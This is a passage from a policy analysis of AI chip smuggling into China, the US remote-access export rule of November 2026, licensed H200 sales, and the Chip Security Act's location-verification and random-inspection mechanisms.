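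Other large numbers are even less reliable. Fernholz writes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI estimates about two million chips entered China by hidden routes in 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI's smuggling report gives a median of 466,000 chips and an upper limit of about 1.1 million. The mistake may have come from adding the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally to that median, which gives about two million. Tom's Hardware mentions a claim that Alice Huang of Megaspeed arranged the smuggling of $7.5 billion worth of hardware, far more than the $4.6 billion her company is known to have imported.

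### Whether the amount matters

By the Computex trade show in 2025, there was already considerable evidence of chip smuggling, though little of it had reached a court. CNAS counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling, and Singapore had arrested three people that February over servers worth $390 million. Nvidia had long denied that there was a problem, and at Computex Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

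By October 2026 Nvidia was arguing instead that smuggling was too small to matter. The Israeli security firm Lava had found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom, through monitoring software that was visible from outside. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who puts diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and calls it tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has.

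Nvidia's percentage may well be right. Nvidia says tens of millions of its chips are in service, and half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000. The cases on Epoch AI's list total about 107,000 chips, excluding Megaspeed, which is still under investigation. But Nvidia's figure covers only smuggling that has reached the courts, and compares it with Nvidia's customers worldwide.

The claim that smuggling is small is much harder to defend when the comparison is with China's own supply. ChinaTalk puts the capacity of Chinese-made AI chips at about 904,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is almost three-quarters of that, and even the low end of its range is about a third. The Chinese chips may also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. Smuggling would be small by comparison only if most of the allegations were false and investigators had missed very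 little.

There is a stronger argument that the amount is small. Before making its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI thought smuggling was unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies, as it wrote in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Its later figures support this view. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter. That was under 6% of a world total of around 20 million, and adding the estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips raises the share to about 9%. The smuggled chips alone are about 3% of the world total, comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time.

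The same 660,000 H100e would increase China's own capacity by 57% and make up roughly a third of the new total. Smuggling therefore adds a lot to China's capacity but changes little about which country has more. The comparison with the world total, 3%, is more relevant to someone worried about the American lead, but it hardly matters to someone worried about what China could do with a given amount of capacity. At the working rate assumed earlier, 660,000 H100e would be enough for 13 simultaneous two-month training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

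That calculation assumes that the chips are in large, well-run clusters. Many reportedly shipped in orders of a few hundred, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not repair large clusters of smuggled chips. It is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. But the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list involve tens of thousands of chips each, which would be easier to keep together.

Chinese developers seem to depend on foreign chips. CNAS reports that the hardware was known for 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, and that only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips. In November 2026, according to Fernholz, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the weights of leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. Nvidia is not allowed to sell Blackwells to China, but the developers could have rented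 them in another country, so the finding does not show that they used smuggled chips.

Renting may well have given China more computing capacity than smuggling. ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese companies could use about 1,026,000 H100e of capacity abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips, though the uncertainty was again very large. If that is roughly right, China would still have had its largest single source of computing capacity even if all smuggling had ended, and most of that capacity was legal at the time.

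## The US rule of November 2026 and the licensed sales to China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best AI chips could usually rent time on them in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for chips going to foreign data centers that provide more than a modest amount of capacity to Chinese companies. The same day, a House committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to buyers in China between December 2025 and May 2026. Very few of the chips seem to have reached China, but the government's willingness to license them raises the question of how dangerous similar smuggled chips are.

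### Why renting needed its own rule

An export control normally applies when a controlled product moves or changes hands. Someone in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia, send it data over the internet and get back the results while the chip stays in Malaysia. US rules already required a license to send advanced chips to China, or to any company abroad with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba.

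After the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the global framework published that January, it was unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed on May 31, 2026, that they did. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had not suspended it. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime. The BIS guidance did not require data centers to stop using those chips.

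The November rule restricts the rental of computing power by controlling the supply of chips to data centers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

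The control can also apply to chips already in a data center. If the operator later starts providing that much capacity to Chinese companies, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer, even though nobody has moved the chips, and the operator needs a license. The main threat against a foreign operator with no business in the United States is probably the loss of future supplies.

BIS also claims that part of this gap never existed. It says the older control on chips "for an entity" based in China always covered data centers where such an entity remotely used more than half of the computing capacity. On that reading, a Malaysian data center with 10,000 chips would have needed a license if a Chinese customer planned to use 6,000 of them. BIS advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report their violations. BIS may therefore consider some of the rented capacity that analysts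 had counted as legal to have been illegal, though a court might disagree.

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cited: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. These are all harms that people could cause with AI, and the list does not include losing control of a superintelligence, although the rule uses the government's new term "SI" for AI.

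### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, or the same number of H200s, which have the same TPP. Epoch AI counts one B200 as two and a half H100s, which makes the limit about 300 B200s, or just over four cabinets of 72 chips.

At the working rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 and more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. They could also run 46 copies of a stolen model with a trillion parameters at one byte per parameter. The limit therefore prevents a very large training run but leaves enough computing power for a good deal of research, or for a small team of hackers with a good model.

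The limit applies to each data center, or to several data centers that share resources and operate as one. A company that rented 700 chips from each of 20 separate operators would have 14,000 without exceeding the limit at any site. It could hardly use them all for one training run, because linking the sites closely enough would make their chips count together toward the limit. But separate sites can still answer customers' questions, so the rule restricts training large models more than running them.

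A company can still apply to exceed the limit, and BIS will decide case by case. Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of capacity to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" and suggests reading it as more than 12 million TPP.

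ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1,026,000 H100e of computing capacity abroad, nearly 1,400 times the limit. If BIS refuses most applications and operators comply, the rule could take away more capacity than smuggling has supplied, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If BIS approves most applications, the rule will mainly produce better records.

The one exemption lets a data center provide any amount of capacity for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier reports this to BIS. This would cover the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. The chips must not be used for anything else, and a system that also writes text or makes images does not qualify.

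The exemption makes the rule harder to enforce because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. A supplier would need a way to tell from outside which of these the chips are doing. Inspectors under an agreement to limit training would have the same problem.

### What a data center must know about its customers

To find out who will use the chips, the supplier must obtain and keep records of the checks the data center makes on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that if the data center withholds this information, the law will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The National Law Review (2026) instead describes the withholding as a red flag that the supplier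 must resolve before proceeding.

The checks also have to go beyond the direct customer. A Singaporean developer that rents 5,000 chips to train a model for Alibaba counts as providing access for Alibaba. The same is true of a customer that merely supplies models to a Chinese company. If "SI" keeps the broad legal meaning that "AI" had, that could cover ordinary software businesses, such as a European firm that rents a large cluster and sells translation software in China. BIS may narrow this after reading the public comments, which are due in January.

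The new test would have been easier to apply to Megaspeed than the old one, because it doesn't depend on who really owns the company. Megaspeed's customer Alibaba is headquartered in China, so renting Alibaba more than about 750 H100s would now require a license.

These checks could still fail, as paperwork allegedly did in the Supermicro case, because a customer willing to lie can invent an owner. Unlike a warehouse, a data center has systems that record who logs in and how much capacity they use. Those records would help an investigator if the operator were honest. A middleman who resells access under his own name would still be hard to spot, as American developers have found with the accounts used for distillation.

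### Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Emirates

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries and can add others to the list. India is not listed, although C4ADS traced some suspicious shipments through it, and smugglers who lose one route may well try another.

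BIS will judge applications partly by how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States. The rule also includes possible penalties, such as import restrictions and new licensing requirements, for governments that tolerate evasion.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their shipments must be reported to BIS every month. The reports list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the number of units and the date. This is most of what an investigator would need to start an inventory. However, the reports do not include serial numbers, without which an inspector could not tell whether the chips in a building were the ones reported.

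Singapore's ministries responded that they were discussing with American officials how to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips, and that they did not condone the use of Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will require data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing the two figures could reveal a site that has imported more chips than it can run.

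A separate rule from July 2026 eases the restrictions on the United Arab Emirates. Most buyers there still need a license for AI chips, but BIS will presume in favor of granting it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, need no license at all. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is exempt for 270 days, until about April 2027. It must then either become an American company or apply for approval.

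The rule also places new duties on factories that make or package chips. They must generally treat an advanced processor as a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule removes some ways of showing this when the designer is from a listed country. They also need a license to ship certain chips to any destination if BIS has not approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers will have immediate trouble unless they already have approval. These provisions make it harder for a Chinese company to have AI chips made abroad under another firm's name.

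### The end of the 2025 rule

The November rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. That rule sorted countries into tiers and would have required licenses for chips almost everywhere. Its replacement focuses on particular countries and customers.

The repeal also removes the only American export control aimed specifically at model weights. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Exporting them would have required a license, and BIS would have presumed against granting one except for a short list of allies.

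The control would have limited where developers could put their own models. A company that wanted to serve customers in Asia from a data center in Malaysia, for example, would have needed permission to copy the weights there. Protecting such a copy now depends much more on the company's own security.

### The chips Washington licensed

While officials worked on remote access, the government loosened its controls on direct sales. In January 2026, a month after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, BIS put the decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption against such sales with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The AMD MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, is just under the first limit, while Nvidia's Blackwells are well over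 it.

Licensed shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Sellers must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders and that the chips are not for military or intelligence use. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that sellers must identify remote users in certain countries, and that Trump imposed a 25% tariff the day after BIS released the rule. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan and brought to the United States for testing are imports first, so the government can collect the tariff when they arrive.

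In November, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish the licensing figures. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, or about 26%. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These four companies, which account for about 31% of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have links to the Chinese military.

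Since an H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and an MI325X does more, the approved chips amount to at least 880,000 H100e. That is a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Alibaba's 75,000 chips are a hundred times what a foreign data center can now provide to Chinese companies without a license.

Far fewer chips were shipped. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told the same committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. The committee's documents mark the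 large orders as "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Nobody has published a total for deliveries.

Chinese reluctance is part of the explanation. By December 2025 Chinese authorities and large technology companies were hesitating over the H200, and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line. The American conditions may also have put buyers off. To ship everything BIS had approved, Nvidia and AMD would have had to sell American customers about 1.8 million chips of the same models, but many of those customers wanted newer ones.

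### Whether smuggling is still a grave threat

The approvals weaken a common argument against smugglers, that an H200 is too dangerous for China to have, because Commerce was prepared to let Tencent buy many thousands of them. Critics of the sales argue that China should not get H200s legally either. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

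The administration answers that licensed sales are controlled, unlike smuggled ones. In the BIS (2026) statement announcing the policy, Kessler said that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". After Mast published the figures, the Commerce Department replied that its January rule had added significant national security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

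This answer works well for Blackwell chips, which the policy still keeps from China and which make up most of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also works for buyers who could never get a license, such as a weapons laboratory. A government may also reasonably object to losing control over who gets its technology, even if it would have approved some of the sales. Smuggling has probably brought far more computing capacity into China than the H200 licenses have, if we count deliveries rather than approvals.

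The answer is weaker for an H200 that ends up at a Chinese technology company. The main difference between the licensed chip and a smuggled one is then the seller's certificate, and BIS has had trouble inspecting users in China to check such certificates. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, calls the policy "unenforceable" and "strategically incoherent". Under that policy, BIS still presumes against licenses for Chinese companies' data centers outside China, which American officials could usually inspect more easily. The choice of buyers is also a concern, because one approved company is a unit of the telecommunications firm ZTE, which pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran.

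Smuggling an H200 is still a crime, but prosecutors now find it much harder to show how much harm any one shipment did.

### Whether controls make slowing down affordable

For people who want an international limit on AI, the best argument for export controls is that they could make American leaders more willing to slow down by keeping China further behind. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be ahead, while a country that is a few weeks ahead may think it is too risky to stop at all.

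They could also slow cheating down. A secret training run that took two months on 50,000 hidden H100s would take ten months on 10,000. The extra months would give inspectors more chances to notice the power use or hear from a whistleblower.

There is some evidence that controls have preserved America's lead. Chinese companies had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, even counting Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. After a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, Rick Crawford, said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage. Nobody outside the briefing can check the evidence they heard, and both men want tighter controls. America's lead in models is smaller than its lead in chips, partly because of distillation.

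A lead can just as easily make an agreement less attractive. American leaders who expect to win have little reason to accept limits, and Chinese leaders may not want to accept a freeze while they are behind. The argument therefore depends on how Washington uses the time the lead provides. So far it has mostly built larger models, and the January policy's stated purpose was to protect American leadership in AI.

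### Counting chips that China buys and chips it makes

Export controls also produce licenses, monthly reports and customer checks that show where foreign-made chips went, and an inspectorate could start from these records. This advantage is greatest when sales are legal. If China had taken all 879,868 chips that Commerce approved, the American government would have had each buyer's name, which it does not have for smuggled chips.

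Strict controls therefore help protect the lead but may make China's chips harder to count, because buyers turn to smugglers or domestic factories. Licensed sales have the opposite effect. Anyone who supports export controls as preparation for an agreement has to decide whether protecting the lead matters more than being able to count the chips.

Domestic production is the larger problem for counting China's AI chips. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that he estimated Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, press reports said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The 910C is somewhat less powerful than an H100. Neither figure is a count of chips Huawei has since made. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the total for all Chinese-made AI chips at about 904,000 H100 equivalents, which is close to the capacity of the H200s and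 MI325Xs that Commerce approved.

Jensen Huang has long blamed the controls for this shift, though he had an obvious interest in selling to China, and Beijing's drive for its own chips is older than the controls. The H200 episode suggests that loosening the controls would not end that drive, since Beijing kept favoring Chinese chips even when offered hundreds of thousands of good American ones. But by then China had been through three years of controls and several sudden reversals, so it might reasonably want a supplier that Washington cannot cut off.

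### Beijing's objections and what Washington could offer

China's government objects to the controls on principle. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. It also called for AI to remain under human control, an aim that a treaty might serve. The November rule is likely to add to its grievance, because it applies to Chinese companies wherever they rent chips and threatens third countries that let them evade it.

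Countries can reach an agreement without trusting each other. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, through a committee called CoCom. In 1987, with those restrictions in force, the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States eliminating a whole class of missiles. Neither government trusted the other much, so both wanted inspections, and the Soviet Union let American inspectors into its bases to check compliance.

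The comparison is weak, though, because the Soviet Union already had missiles that it could give up if the United States gave up its own. China would be accepting a limit on chips that the United States was trying to deny it anyway, and it might suspect that inspections were a way to find targets for the next round of controls. The United States would probably have to relax some controls to make an agreement worth signing for China.

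The US government has already shown that it will bargain over its export controls. It allowed sales of the H20 and H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, and former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that it has also traded national security decisions for trade concessions. Each restriction it gives up this way leaves it with less to offer China in exchange for inspections.

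The November rule offers China nothing in return for better behavior. Singapore and Malaysia can make licenses easier to get by cooperating with American enforcement, and the Emirates have already gained better terms, partly by promising to prevent diversion. For China, BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for any chip more powerful than an H200 or MI325X, whatever Beijing does about smuggling or inspections. If the United States wanted the controls to help secure an agreement, it could specify which ones it would relax if China declared its chip inventory and allowed regular visits to the data centers that hold the chips.

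## The Chip Security Act: checking where a chip is

The monthly reports required under the November rule will show where American companies ship AI chips, but not whether a chip has since been moved. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to check. In early December 2026 it looked likely to become law within weeks. One method it allows is timing a signal exchanged with the chip to calculate the farthest away it could be. Such a check could show that a chip had left Malaysia, but not who was using it or for what.

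### What the bill requires

Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the House version in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). This section describes the wording in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered to the House defense bill on June 28. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland writes that the final negotiations changed the bill very little.

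Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning China, any other country under a US arms embargo, or any country that Commerce adds. The requirement covers chips and computers designed or marketed for AI data centers. It applies to exporters and chip designers such as Nvidia, but exempts factories that only make chips to other companies' designs.

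The bill accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another organization Commerce considers reliable that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal, using a trusted "landmark" server
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip hasn't been diverted

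Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It might accept a signed statement from a large American cloud company in Germany and demand signal checks from a startup in Malaysia. The original bill was stricter and would have required location verification on every exported chip within 180 days. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision from that July, extended the deadline to a year and added audits and company statements as alternatives. Commerce could comply with the current version without ordering any signal checks.

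The duty to report problems has also weakened. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, write that chipmakers would have to notify the government of suspected diversion. The committee's March text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, did require such reports, but the June text only allows Commerce to require them.

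If the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by about July 2027, propose rules by September and have final rules in force by December. It would then have until late 2028 to study improvements and up to two more years to require them. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that better mechanisms might be four years away. These are deadlines, so Commerce could move faster.

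The bill would cover chips already abroad only if someone moved or transferred them again, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

### The defense bill and the companion bills

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for half a century, so lawmakers like to attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The House passed its version of this year's bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's status page, *FY2027 NDAA*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report from that month reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said senators already planned to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in their version. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put all three in the combined bill,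 according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress still has to pass that bill.

The main uncertainty is whether the White House will support the bills. In 2025 it backed an Nvidia lobbying campaign that got another chip measure removed from the defense bill. It has contributed wording to the current bills but had not endorsed them as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

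The first companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a revised version with permanent bans in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so the length of the sales ban is unclear. The act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which could make it harder for a president to loosen them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The second companion bill, the Match Act, covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign toolmakers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These companies would need US permission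 to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing outright. If the Match Act slowed Chinese chip production, there would be fewer chips that no Western seller has on record. Beijing has denounced all three bills.

### Timing a signal

A location check requires each chip to store a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature, which the server can check without knowing the key. The number is new each time, so a smuggler can't record a response and replay it later. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

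Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the response arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds for each direction:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed = 2.5 ms × 200 km/ms = 500 km

The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to produce the signature. A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by slowing the response, but can't make it seem closer than it is. The exception is a radio or laser link through air, where signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond. Someone who built one could respond from up to 750 km away in the same 5 milliseconds, so a cautious inspector would use the larger figure.

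To enforce export controls, Commerce needs to rule out that a chip is in China, but it doesn't need the chip's exact location. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the island of Hainan in southern China. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, even by the fastest possible link, so it can't be on Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. That would be enough for the many data centers in southern Malaysia. Ruling out China is harder near its border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within about a millisecond, and ordinary network delays could easily push it over that limit. For such places, Commerce would need a server inside the data center, or inspectors.

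The method also depends on keeping the key secret. A smuggler who extracted the key from a chip could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the server while the chip ran in Shanghai. Forwarding the server's number to the chip in Shanghai wouldn't work, because the round trip through fiber takes nearly 40 milliseconds. So the smuggler would have to break the chip's security or take over the landmark server, and both are much harder than moving a serial-number sticker.

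Smugglers could more easily disconnect a chip than fake its location. The chip would then stop responding to checks, so the rules have to make the owner responsible for explaining why. In 2025, CNAS proposed that foreign owners should have to prove periodically, as a condition of importing chips, that the chips were not in China. Under such a rule, the dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have failed the first check because they had no working chips to sign a response. Company-1 bought its servers over two years, so an early failed check could have stopped later deliveries, but the first servers would still have been gone.

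Chips in storage don't transmit their location either. A company like Megaspeed could truthfully say that thousands of its chips were still in boxes, and somebody would have to visit the warehouse to confirm it.

### What a location doesn't reveal

A location check would find nothing wrong with the chips that Alibaba rents from Megaspeed, because they are where they should be. It can't show who has logged in or what the chips are running. The original bill, as shown in the 2025 markup, would have required Commerce to study "workload verification", or methods for checking what a chip is computing. The June 2026 text leaves this out but lets Commerce examine other methods it considers appropriate.

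Each response also shows only where a chip was at that moment. If checks came every six months, a smuggler could use a chip in China for months before anyone noticed. Daily checks would greatly shorten that time.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the bill provides for locating chips but not disabling them. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, plans to propose a stricter rule next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the license before connecting. Without such a rule, the government's main leverage is over the buyer's next order, which matters less to a company that has already bought all the chips it wants.

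### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can test a claim about thousands of chips without examining all of them. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one missing is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

In the Megaspeed case, about 37% of the imported chips were not in Nvidia's count. Suppose the company had declared them all and that 37% really were gone. Each random check would have a 63% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance of ten in a row is 0.63^10, or about 1%, so ten checks would find a gap with 99% probability. Small gaps take far more work:

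| Share of chips missing | Number missing out of 136,000 | Checks for 95% probability | Checks for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 50,000 | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 13,600 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 1,360 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 136 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |

Detecting a 1% gap takes about 300 checks whether a company has 20,000 chips or two million. But 1% of two million is 20,000 chips, about ten times what a two-month training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would need at the working rate assumed earlier. Inspectors would have to check about 1,500 chips in a stock of a million to have a 95% chance of noticing that 2,000 were missing. At 15 minutes a check, ten people could do that in a working week, not counting travel.

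A sample is better at showing that chips are missing than at showing how many. If one chip in a sample of ten is missing, the share missing overall could be 5% or 40%. Data centers also send broken chips away for repair, so inspectors looking for a 1% gap would have to check any missing chips against the repair records. Inspectors can only sample from the list they are given, so a chip that nobody declared will never come up, however large the sample. They therefore also need material accounting based on sales and import records.

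The formula also assumes that the owner can't prepare for the checks. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at each of two data centers but has only 6,300 at each. If inspectors announce a visit to the first site a week ahead, the company can truck in 3,700 chips from the second, or about 460 servers with eight chips each. Every chip the inspectors look for will then be there. Before they reach the second site, the company can truck 7,400 chips to it from the first. Ten checks at either site would have no chance of finding the gap, although the formula gives a 99% probability.

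To prevent this, inspectors could visit both sites on the same day or arrive with too little notice for anyone to move the servers. They could also seal the servers at the first site. The bill mentions only "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that this would allow visits at regular, predictable intervals. She is right that the bill doesn't require random visits, but it doesn't forbid them either, so Commerce could still require short-notice visits in its regulations.

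Dummy servers cause a different error, because an inspector who mistakes one for a real server counts a missing chip as present. If inspectors recognize only a share *d* of the dummies, the formula has to use *f* × *d* in place of *f*. If they recognize none, no number of checks would reveal the problem. With 37% of the chips replaced by dummies and inspectors recognizing one dummy in 20, ten checks would find a problem only about 17% of the time.

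The inspector needs a test that a dummy server can't pass. Having the server switched on would help, but having each chip sign a random number would be better, because the signature identifies the chip. An inspector standing beside the server doesn't need to time the signal to know where the chip is.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technology in private with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*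 (2026). This is one cosponsor's account of a conversation, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in. On November 30, 2026, the day before Jensen Huang faced questions from House committees, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to confirm their chips' locations with the software, according to Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*.

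It is therefore hard to call tracking infeasible for customers who cooperate. A fairer criticism is that it is untested, because voluntary use is little evidence of how well it would work against smugglers with good engineers and a lot of money at stake. The bill partly allows for this by requiring Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale and letting it fall back on inspections where the technology isn't ready.

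Software that responds to an outside server also gives hackers one more thing to attack. A location check needs only a signed number and doesn't have to touch the customer's data. A remote off switch would be much more dangerous, since anyone who took control of it could shut down a data center. The bill does not direct Commerce to require an off switch, or anything else that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's security. The word "meaningfully" was not in the July 2025 markup, so this protection has become slightly weaker. Foster's idea of chips that need a license to operate would bring back the larger risk, and its supporters would have to explain how they would protect the licensing system.

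The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates it at $12 million through 2031 for ten extra employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about the price of 43 of the H100 servers in the Lui case. Ten people could not do much inspecting around the world while also writing rules and processing licenses, so the low estimate fits best with a system that relies mostly on companies or signals to check where chips are.

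CBO also expects the cost to private companies to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a mandate as expensive. The estimate covers only the cost of giving Commerce information. It leaves out anything companies must do to get an export license, so it is not an estimate of the cost of building and running the location checks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September that signal checks were the cheapest of the methods the bill allows, according to Infobae.

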